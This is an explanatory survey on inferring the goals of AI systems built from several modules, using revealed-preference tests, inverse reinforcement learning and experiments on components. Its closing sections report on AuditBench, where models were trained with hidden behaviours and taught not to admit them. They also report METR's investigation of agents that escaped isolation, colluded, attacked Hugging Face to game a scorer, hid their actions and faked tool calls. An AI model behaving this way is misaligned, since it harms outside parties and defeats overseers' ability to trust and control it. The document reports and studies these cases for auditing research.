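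If purchases meet these stricter conditions, Chiappori and Naidoo would lean towards the uncooperative model, since an efficient household would usually meet them only by coincidence. That argument requires the observer to know which goods benefit both members. It is less persuasive for software, where a module with no use for searches is an ordinary design and would produce the same pattern.

An engineer who controls the allowances can run a better test by varying how they are split. Naidoo shows that, under some further assumptions about preferences, efficiency is testable if the observer can see how income is divided, the divisions range from one extreme to the other, and the observer knows one shared good and one private good for each member. In the uncooperative assistant, searches take 6,000 tokens when one module has the entire budget and only 4,000 when the modules have similar allowances.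 In an efficient assistant whose modules value searches differently, spending on searches is lowest when the module that values them less has all the influence, which leaves the other module nothing for its own tool. To test for efficiency, the engineer can therefore find the split where spending on searches is lowest and see whether the assistant still buys both workers and checks there.

Varying the prices can also help distinguish the efficient model from the uncooperative one. Cherchye and colleagues use mixed integer programming to test whether a finite record fits the uncooperative model. They find that neither model's conditions imply the other's, so some records fit only the efficient model and others only the uncooperative one. This is because the amounts the two modules would pay for another search add up to its price in an efficient system, while in an uncooperative system each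 contributor's amount alone equals the price. On Russian household survey data, the two tests were about equally good at detecting random behaviour.

This seems to conflict with the result on smooth demand, where the known condition for uncooperative households is weaker than the one for efficient households, so efficient households always satisfy it. But nobody has shown that meeting this condition is enough for an uncooperative explanation to exist, so a stronger condition might separate the models there as well.

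### Testing for equilibrium with component logs

We can test directly for Nash equilibrium using a log of each module's purchases. The theory assumes that each module maximises its own objective within its own budget, though that objective may depend on what the other modules do. Krishnamurthy warns that, in a general game, this dependence may let the theory fit any data.

To see why, suppose module A alone made the choices that violated GARP, buying four workers and two checks on Monday and two workers and four checks on Tuesday. If module B behaved differently on the two days, we can suppose that its behaviour made workers more useful to module A on Monday and checks more useful on Tuesday. We can explain any pair of choices this way.

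A potential game is more restrictive. In such a game, one function, called the potential, rises whenever an agent changes its own action in a way that improves its own objective. Using the earlier notation, a log is consistent with equilibrium in a game with a concave potential if there are numbers φ_t and λⁱ_t, with every λⁱ_t above zero, such that

φ_s − φ_t ≤ λ¹_t p_t·(x¹_s − x¹_t) + … + λᴹ_t p_t·(xᴹ_s − xᴹ_t)

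for every pair of occasions s and t. Here φ_t is the value of the potential on occasion t, and there is one term for each of the M agents. The separate Afriat tests have an inequality for each agent, while this test puts all the agents into the same inequality. With three agents and ten occasions, the linear programme has 100 inequalities and 40 unknowns.

On each of the two days, module A's choice from the other day would have cost 2,000 tokens less, so in thousands of tokens its cost difference is −2 both times. What happens next depends on module B:

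| Module B's purchases | B's cost difference, Monday and Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same on both days | 0 and 0 | Fails |
| Three searches on Monday, five on Tuesday, at 1,000 tokens each | 2 and −2 | Passes |
| The same reversal as module A | −2 and −2 | Fails |

In the middle row, both inequalities hold if λ for module B on Monday is large enough. Under the theory, module B's additional searches then account for module A's inconsistency. A general game could also explain the last row, with each module reacting to the other, but a concave potential game cannot.

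Passing this test is not evidence that the modules interact. Modules that ignore each other will also pass if each one passes its own test, because summing their separate Afriat inequalities gives the inequality above.

The potential also shows how components with no common aim can appear to have one. In a smooth game with a strictly concave potential, the agents' equilibrium choices are the ones that maximise the potential. In the search example, the potential is

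log(searches) + log(workers) + log(checks),

where each quantity is the amount spent. With 12,000 tokens, this is highest when each tool receives 4,000, which is exactly how the free-riding modules spend them. The sum of the modules' own objectives, also in logarithms, counts searches twice because both modules benefit from them. It is highest when searches receive 6,000. An observer who fitted a single objective to the bill could recover the potential, which is neither module's objective and doesn't measure their joint benefit.

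### Why multi-agent IRL needs an equilibrium assumption

In multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst tries to infer a reward for each of several agents acting in the same environment. Whether an action serves an agent's reward depends on what the other agents do, so the analyst needs a theory of how the agents' choices are related. Krishnamurthy notes that multi-agent IRL assumes coordination, whereas revealed-preference methods first test for it.

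The inferred objectives depend on how the analyst assumes the modules' choices are combined. Suppose the assistant spends 4,000 tokens on each of its three tools, and each module's objective is a weighted average of the logarithms of spending on searches and on its own tool. An analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium with equal allowances infers that each module gives searches half of the weight, while one who assumes an efficient outcome with equal decision weights infers one third. Both accounts match the observed spending exactly.

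If the modules are free-riding, an analyst who assumes efficiency will mistake their failure to cooperate for a lack of interest in searches. This resembles the earlier ambiguity between an agent's reward and its planner, except that the analyst is now uncertain about the relationship between several agents.

### A controller that divides the budget

When a controller hands out tokens to other components, even a perfect log of each component's purchases can exaggerate the differences between their objectives.

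In *Allocation among multiple selves*, Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025) model a person as three decision makers. A central executive called Ego divides resources between an impulsive self, Hot, and another self with different preferences, Cold. Ego cares only about how well Hot and Cold do, and they both care about what the person consumes in total. In equilibrium, neither Hot nor Cold gets its favourite affordable bundle, and each chooses a more extreme bundle than it would if it controlled all the resources.

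When two modules have separate budgets, each can leave the other to buy what the other's objective favours. Suppose a controller gives modules A and B 5,000 tokens each, and both objectives depend on the assistant's total spending on workers and checks. Module A's objective is highest when 70 per cent of that total goes to workers, and module B's when 30 per cent does. If module A controlled all 10,000 tokens, it would spend 7,000 on workers and 3,000 on checks. With separate budgets, module A does best to spend all its tokens on workers while module B spends all of its own on checks. The total is then split evenly, which maximises neither module's objective.

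Module A never buys a check in the log, but it would start if module B stopped buying them. An observer who saw only the log might wrongly conclude that checks are worthless to module A. Module A's purchases would pass an Afriat test run on them alone, because they fit an objective that counts only workers. The model describes people, so applying it to AI controllers is an analogy, but the reasoning would apply to any components that care about a shared total and choose in this way.

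### Two objectives mistaken for one

Cao and colleagues' theorem uses a second environment to identify a reward, and it requires the reward to be the same in both environments. If the data come from components with different rewards, usually no single reward fits all the data, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong. But sometimes a single reward does fit, and it may describe neither component.

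Recall the drafting module that checked 80 per cent of unchecked drafts and 20 per cent of checked ones. Suppose the checker then broke, so that every action led to an unchecked draft, and an engineer replaced the drafting module at the same time without telling the observer. The new module checks 40 per cent of unchecked drafts and 4 per cent of checked ones. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, as before, these rewards produce that behaviour:

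| | Old module's reward | New module's reward | Common reward that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an unchecked draft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check an unchecked draft | 2.63 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Send a checked draft | 0 | 0 | 3.39 |
| Check a checked draft | −0.14 | −3.19 | 0.20 |

The old module's reward favours running a first check, and the new module's reward penalises every check. Neither reward depends on whether the draft the assistant sends has been checked. The common reward, however, strongly favours sending checked drafts. The observer would conclude that the assistant values accuracy and puts up with checking to get it, although no module has ever had that objective.

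The theorem makes this mistake look better supported than it is. The two environments satisfy the rank condition, so the common reward is unique up to a constant. If a single reward produced all the data, it must be the one in the last column, but the theorem doesn't show that a single reward did.

Such a coincidence is less likely the more conditions the data must satisfy. In this example there is only one condition, that the log-odds of checking fall by the same amount between unchecked and checked drafts in both environments. In general, two environments that satisfy the rank condition, each with n states and k actions, impose n(k − 2) + 1 conditions. With two actions, there is one condition regardless of the number of states. With ten actions and a hundred states, there are 801, so an accidental exact match is very unlikely.

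Small samples make accidental matches more likely, because the analyst can only check whether the conditions hold approximately. A third environment would help by adding n(k − 1) more conditions.

### When separate budgets help

Separate budgets cause much less trouble if the observer knows each one and sees them vary independently. Suppose searches are private again, each module maximises its own objective, and neither module affects the other. An engineer gives module A ten more units and leaves module B's allowance unchanged. Total spending rises by 6 on workers and by 4 on searches, and both increases must come from module A. Giving module B ten more units raises spending on checks by 4 and on searches by 6. The observer can therefore recover a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 without knowing which module ran each search. A fixed hidden allowance doesn't affect these estimates, because it cancels out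 when the observer compares spending before and after each increase.

Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, describe a more general result that Chiappori and co-authors proved in 2004. The observer sees how total demand depends on prices and on each person's income. If each person's demand meets certain conditions, this relationship identifies everyone's preferences, even if nobody has an exclusive good.

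Varying one person's income while holding the others' incomes fixed reveals how that person spends additional money, but not which purchases they make regardless of income. In the assistant, either module might be responsible for a number of searches that depends only on prices. Because each module is a single maximiser, its own Slutsky matrix must be symmetric, and the analyst can use this to assign those searches.

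The result needs at least three goods and two conditions on income effects. Let v be the additional amount of a good that a person buys per unit of additional income. For every good, v must change as income rises. There must also be two goods, neither of them the first on the list, for which

∂/∂w log(∂v/∂w)

differs, where w is the person's income. Modules that spend fixed fractions fail the first condition, because each additional token always buys the same mix. In the example, the observer could recover their objectives only by knowing the fixed-fraction formula in advance.

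If an engineer can reduce allowances to zero, one shortcut is to do so for every module but one, so that total demand is just the remaining module's demand. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the corresponding point about markets to Balasko, and note that the later results are more useful because they don't need such extreme incomes.

If the observed prices and incomes eventually come close to every relevant combination, a finite number of observations can reveal which of two bundles a person prefers, unless the person considers them equally good. But no fixed number is enough for every pair of bundles. The proof also assumes a limit on how abruptly preferences can change between similar bundles, and no finite record can test that assumption.

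All of this depends on the modules not reacting to each other's spending. In the free-riding example, where each module has 6,000 tokens, giving module A another 1,500 raises spending on workers, searches and checks by 500 each. Module A has no use for checks, but module B moves 500 tokens from searches to checks because module A is now funding more searches. An observer who didn't know about the free-riding would attribute the extra checks to module A. If the observer knows that only module B uses checks, the same result is evidence that the modules are interacting.

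### When only total demand is visible

If the observer can't see the individual budgets, the outcome depends on what kinds of preferences are possible. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, study consumers with homothetic preferences, which means that at given prices each consumer buys goods in the same proportions at any income. Let Eᵢ(p) be the lowest cost at prices p of giving consumer i one unit of utility, and let βᵢ be that consumer's share of total income. The whole population then demands what a single consumer would demand if that consumer's cost function were

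log E(p) = β₁ log E₁(p) + … + βₙ log Eₙ(p).

Modules with constant separate allowances therefore pass GARP as a group whenever their objectives are all homothetic, even if those objectives have nothing in common.

Different groups of modules can have the same combined spending. Suppose two modules have equal allowances and buy only workers and checks. If one spends 60 per cent of its allowance on workers and the other spends 40, half of their combined spending always goes to each tool. The same is true if they spend 70 and 30 per cent, or if a single module spends half on each. An auditor who sees only the combined spending can therefore calculate only a range for how much the modules would gain from a price cut. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show how to calculate such ranges, and find that treating the population as one representative consumer gives the lowest estimate of the gains.

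Total demand does identify the distribution of preferences and incomes when the possible preferences have the simplex property, which means that each preference can be written in only one way as an average of preferences that can't be split further. Linear preferences over two goods have this property. Suppose one module treats a worker as worth two checks and has 40 per cent of the tokens, while another treats a worker as worth five checks and has the rest. Each buys whichever tool gives it more for its tokens. As the price of a worker rises past that of two checks, spending on workers falls from 100 to 60 per cent of the total, and past the price of five checks it falls to zero. As with the gambles offered to the routed modules, the prices at which spending drops reveal the objectives, and the sizes of the drops reveal the shares of the tokens.

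## What do experiments on components and access to internals add?

An engineer with access to the assistant's internals can read the code to see which module calls which, and can switch a module off, change its decision weight or run it alone. This evidence settles some questions that no record of behaviour could. Other questions remain open because someone still has to decide what the parts of the code represent.

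### Reading a goal from a system's structure

Suppose a robot has to move box A into storage, and box B is in the way. The top level of its program calls for gripping A. A lower level determines that B has to move first and calls a subroutine to grip it. The subroutine turns on a radio, then grips B, and the robot finishes the job.

Everything except turning on the radio makes sense if the goal is to store box A. Two different subroutines could produce this run. In the first, the only goal is to have box B in the gripper, but the list of plans for achieving it mistakenly includes turning on the radio. The subroutine turns on the radio, detects that B is still loose and moves on to a plan that works. In the second, the goal has two parts, a gripped box and "enjoyment", and the radio supplies the enjoyment, which is not an objective of the rest of the program.

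An engineer can tell the two versions of the subroutine apart by reading the code, or by starting the subroutine with B already in the gripper. In that case, the first version would do nothing and the second would still turn on the radio.

The code around a component can show what the component is for. Suppose a planner proposes a single plan, "turn on the radio and grip B", and the routine that called it keeps running proposed plans until the gripper holds B. This loop would show that the planner's task is to get hold of B, even if every name in the program were blanked out. How good the plan is depends on code elsewhere. Turning on the radio is wasteful if a higher-level routine penalizes every step, but useful if a higher-level routine requires the radio to be on, even though that requirement doesn't appear in the planner's own code.

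The goal of the whole robot may be unclear too. If the subroutine has the enjoyment goal, the robot's goal could be storage, music or a mixture. Several of these answers fit equally well unless the robot has a module that reviews and rewrites the rest of the program, which would provide some evidence. If the module deleted the enjoyment goal, storage would look like the overall aim. If it examined that goal and kept it, a mixture would look more likely.

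### Why labels are assumptions

With black-box access, an observer can run a system in any environment and record what it does. White-box access also lets the observer see the program and follow it step by step, though its variables and modules have meaningless names. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows what each module does, for example that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions.

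Complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't determine its program, since a programmer can always add a calculation whose result the program discards. Even with complete access to the program, more than one set of labels can fit its components. Suppose two modules read the incoming data and pass results to a third, which selects the action. An analyst can call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing how the modules are connected.

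The analyst could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two modules only pass their inputs on unchanged and the third contains everything else. This labelling is simpler because it needs fewer boundaries, but it amounts to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, in which the planner alone determines the behaviour and the reward has no effect. Even if modules make programs shorter, a search for the simplest description might not find the real ones, because the division that makes a program shortest need not be the one that separates its preferences from its beliefs.

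Further assumptions can narrow the choice of which module to label "preferences". Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that barely changes with new data is a better candidate. This rule would give the wrong answer for an assistant whose engineer adjusts a module's objective every day but never updates the assistant's model of its tools.

A developer's names for variables are better evidence, though they can be wrong. A variable called "accuracy" might track the length of a draft, if longer drafts happened to be more accurate when the developer tested it. An engineer can check this by giving the module short accurate drafts and long inaccurate ones. Most internal quantities in a trained network have no names, so the analyst has to both name them and test the names.

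### Removing a component

Removing a module shows what the rest of the assistant does without it. In the earlier example with added values, the record couldn't rule out that the accuracy module, which responds to calculations, also added 5 to the log-odds of checking each draft while the speed module subtracted 5. Switching off the speed module would distinguish these cases. The assistant would check half of the drafts that contain no calculation if there are no such constants, and more than 99 per cent of them if the accuracy module always adds 5.

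The result of removing a module is harder to interpret if the remaining modules react. In the free-riding example, modules A and B each had 6,000 tokens. Each spent 2,000 on searches that benefited both and 4,000 on its own tool, which for module B was checks. Without module A, module B has to run all its searches itself, and it does best to spend 3,000 tokens on searches and 3,000 on checks. Spending on checks therefore falls by 1,000 tokens, although module A never ran a check and has no use for them. An engineer who treated this fall as a measure of module A's objective would wrongly conclude that module A valued checks.

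Backups cause the opposite mistake. If each module runs a final check whenever the other hasn't, removing only one of them changes nothing, and the engineer might conclude that neither contributes to accuracy.

In a mixture-of-experts language model, an engineer can remove an expert by preventing the router from choosing it. If the model then gets worse at legal questions, that expert helped to answer them. This is evidence of the expert's function, but not of an objective. Counting the tokens the router sends to each expert gives weaker evidence of function, because another expert might have handled the same tokens just as well.

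### Changing a decision weight

A small change in a module's weight disturbs the system less than removal does, and it can reveal components that the output alone cannot. In an earlier example, two pairs of equally weighted components, A with B and C with D, produced identical output, although only C favoured long answers. Suppose the engineer raises the first component's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the other's to 0.4:

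| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, either pair | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| More weight on A | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| More weight on C | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Long answers become rarer if the components are A and B, and more common if they are C and D. The engineer can also calculate the exact log-odds of a short answer over a long one for each component. The system's log-odds are a weighted average of the two components' log-odds, so two settings of the weights give two equations for two unknowns. If the components are A and B, the solution is about 1.61 for A and 0.22 for B, which matches their distributions.

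The weight setting plays the same role as a distribution factor in the household model, with the advantage that an engineer can check in the code that it changes nothing else. The components must also stay fixed between the two readings. If they continue to learn, the second reading will reflect their new values as well as the new weights. The method recovers only the distributions that the weights multiply, so if A is itself a pool of several parts, it does not recover those parts separately.

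### Testing a component alone

An engineer who runs a module by itself doesn't have to separate its choices from those of other modules. The engineer can give it a budget, vary the token prices and apply Afriat's test, or design a series of choices as Amin and Singh propose. The ambiguities that affect any single optimiser remain, and the results apply to the assistant only if the module has the same objective alone as inside the system.

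That assumption may well be false for a language model that receives a specialist role when it joins the system, because Wen found that such roles reduced compliance with GARP. However, a change in behaviour doesn't prove a change in objective. In the example of a controller that divides the budget, the module that bought only workers would, with the same objective, also have bought checks if it had controlled all the tokens.

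Economists make the same assumption when they use single people's purchases to infer the preferences of people in couples. *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) tests this assumption without data on who consumed what within a couple, or on the same person's purchases before and after a relationship began. People's preferences differ, and those who form couples may differ from those who stay single, so the test compares whole populations.

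Each comparison matches a couple with a single man and a single woman, and tests whether the couple's purchases could still be efficient if its members had the singles' preferences. For example, suppose the man's choices show that he prefers the second period's purchases to the first's, and the woman's show that she prefers the third's to the first's. An efficient couple with those preferences would not make its first-period purchases if it could have afforded the second and third periods' purchases combined.

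With three goods and three periods, there are about 2.1 million combinations of choice patterns. Efficiency allows 475,136 of them, but only 2,996 remain if the couple must also share the singles' preferences. If preferences are stable, some mixture of those 2,996 must match the frequency of each pattern among couples, single men and single women. A low p-value means sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between the data and the closest mixture.

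| Survey | Samples tested | Couples per sample | Singles per sample | p-values | Samples with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1 | 605 | 463 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Russian | 10 | 252–328 | 212–308 | 0.002–0.176 | 2 |
| Spanish | 10 | 93–154 | 4–15 | 0.004–0.498 | 4 |

Hubner concludes that all three surveys provide evidence against stable preferences. The Dutch result is strong, but the Russian results are mostly borderline, and the Spanish samples contain too few singles to provide much evidence. The evidence was more mixed for goods that couples share, such as housing and energy, and tests on the Dutch data did not reject stability among people who spent little. A rejection could also mean that another assumption is wrong, such as that couples are efficient or that neither partner benefits from the other's purchases.

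An engineer can test stability more directly by running the same module both alone and inside the assistant. Suppose the module makes Monday's choice from the first section inside the assistant and Tuesday's choice alone. Together the two choices violate GARP, so if the module's objective depends only on its own purchases and rises with them, it can't have been the same both times. If the objective also depends on what other modules do, the engineer would have to keep their behaviour constant, perhaps by replaying their recorded messages while the module runs alone.

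### Measuring whether a component has a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how well a goal explains a decision. MEG measures how much better than random guessing one can predict the decision by assuming that it serves a particular utility function.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The assumption that the mouse wants cheese doesn't determine how reliably it gets any, so the method considers every possible rate of success. For each rate, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids building in further assumptions. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, and the score is

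0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score zero. Changing the units of utility or reversing its sign doesn't affect the score, so a mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19, the same as one that reached it 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score instead.

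Any variable in a causal model can be the decision, so an analyst could choose one module's output and treat the rest of the assistant as its environment. Suppose half of all drafts contain an error, a check always removes it, and the accuracy module checks 80 per cent of the drafts with errors and 20 per cent of the others. If the proposed goal is a correct final answer, the module scores about 0.10, because this goal explains why it checks faulty drafts but not why it usually leaves correct ones alone. Adding a suitable penalty for each check explains both and raises the score to 0.19.

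A component's score depends on the system around it. If another module later removed every error, the accuracy module could no longer affect whether the final answer was correct, so its score for that goal would fall to zero even if it behaved as before.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on agents that had to cross a small grid and avoid a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agents' moves became more random. The researchers then enlarged the goal from one square to a region of several. Scores for the true reward fell because more kinds of behaviour did well on it, but the score stayed high when the algorithm could choose the utility function. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted better than the true reward. An analyst who relied on the best fit would have inferred too narrow a goal.

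The score also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the environment, which isn't possible with only a log of past behaviour.

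Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores measure only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. For example, a mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the analyst has to decide which of these goals to put into the model. They also consider two mice that smell the same cheese. Because each mouse reacts to the other's moves, a model of a single agent in a passive environment no longer applies. The analyst has to use game theory and assume either that the mice cooperate or that they compete.

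This second argument is a serious problem for scoring one component of a system whose modules negotiate. It matters less when modules run in a fixed order and later ones never influence earlier ones. The argument about granularity applies in both cases, but an analyst can still use the scores to compare two proposed goals for the same module using the same variables, as in the example of the accuracy module. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

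They also doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But many different sets of weights can do the same task, and the classifiers were given only the raw weights, so we can infer little from this result about what an analyst could learn from a network's activations or by running it on examples.

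### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared audits with and without access to internals. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly holding a geopolitical loyalty. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model further, by one of two methods, not to admit to its behaviour.

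An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses captured the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
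| Chat, and many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent had access to internals only in the last row, where it did worse than with chat alone. Other internal tools helped with some models. Among models that learned from documents and received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat to 46.9 per cent with internal tools. Among models that learned from conversations, internal tools made almost no difference.

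The models' internals may contain more useful information than these figures suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence when tested separately and still not help the agent. Sometimes the agent used the tool too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

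The success rate also depended on how the models had acquired their behaviour. Continuing varied texts exposed the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned it from documents, but helped much less with those that had learned it from conversations. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know whether it had a hidden behaviour, let alone how it had acquired one. The benchmark also tests whether an auditor can describe a behaviour, which is easier than identifying an objective, and each model is a single system without separate components.

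### Inferring motives from actions, messages and reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Investigators at METR, which evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent.

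Each agent had to submit a secret string, or "flag", to prove that it had broken into its target. METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to look for answers. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. They hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

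As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had. An observer who saw only their actions and assumed they understood the scorer might have concluded that they didn't care about passing. Bellot and colleagues describe this problem of separating objectives from beliefs, and the agents' written reasoning helped to solve it here. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat more credible.

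It is harder to say what each agent valued apart from passing its own task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which could mean they valued the group's success. METR also reports a general inclination to help "peers". But agents that acted as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so the agents they recruited may have had almost nothing to lose by helping.

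The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Those agents' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what each would have chosen independently.

Experiments might distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could truthfully tell an agent that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether it still joins the attack. The researcher could also ask an agent to help when helping would clearly make it lose its own score. METR couldn't run such tests on the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model even from its own researchers.

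The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, although the cases METR found were small trials. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents. They found that its analyses often uncritically reflected the perspective of the agent in the transcript.

Neither METR nor Sheshadri and colleagues recovered separate objectives for the components of a deployed system. The audited models were built for a benchmark, and the agents in the July incident were mostly copies of one research model working on test tasks. Rothkopf and Ballard did estimate the weights of separate modules, but only for a simulated walker whose modules they already knew.
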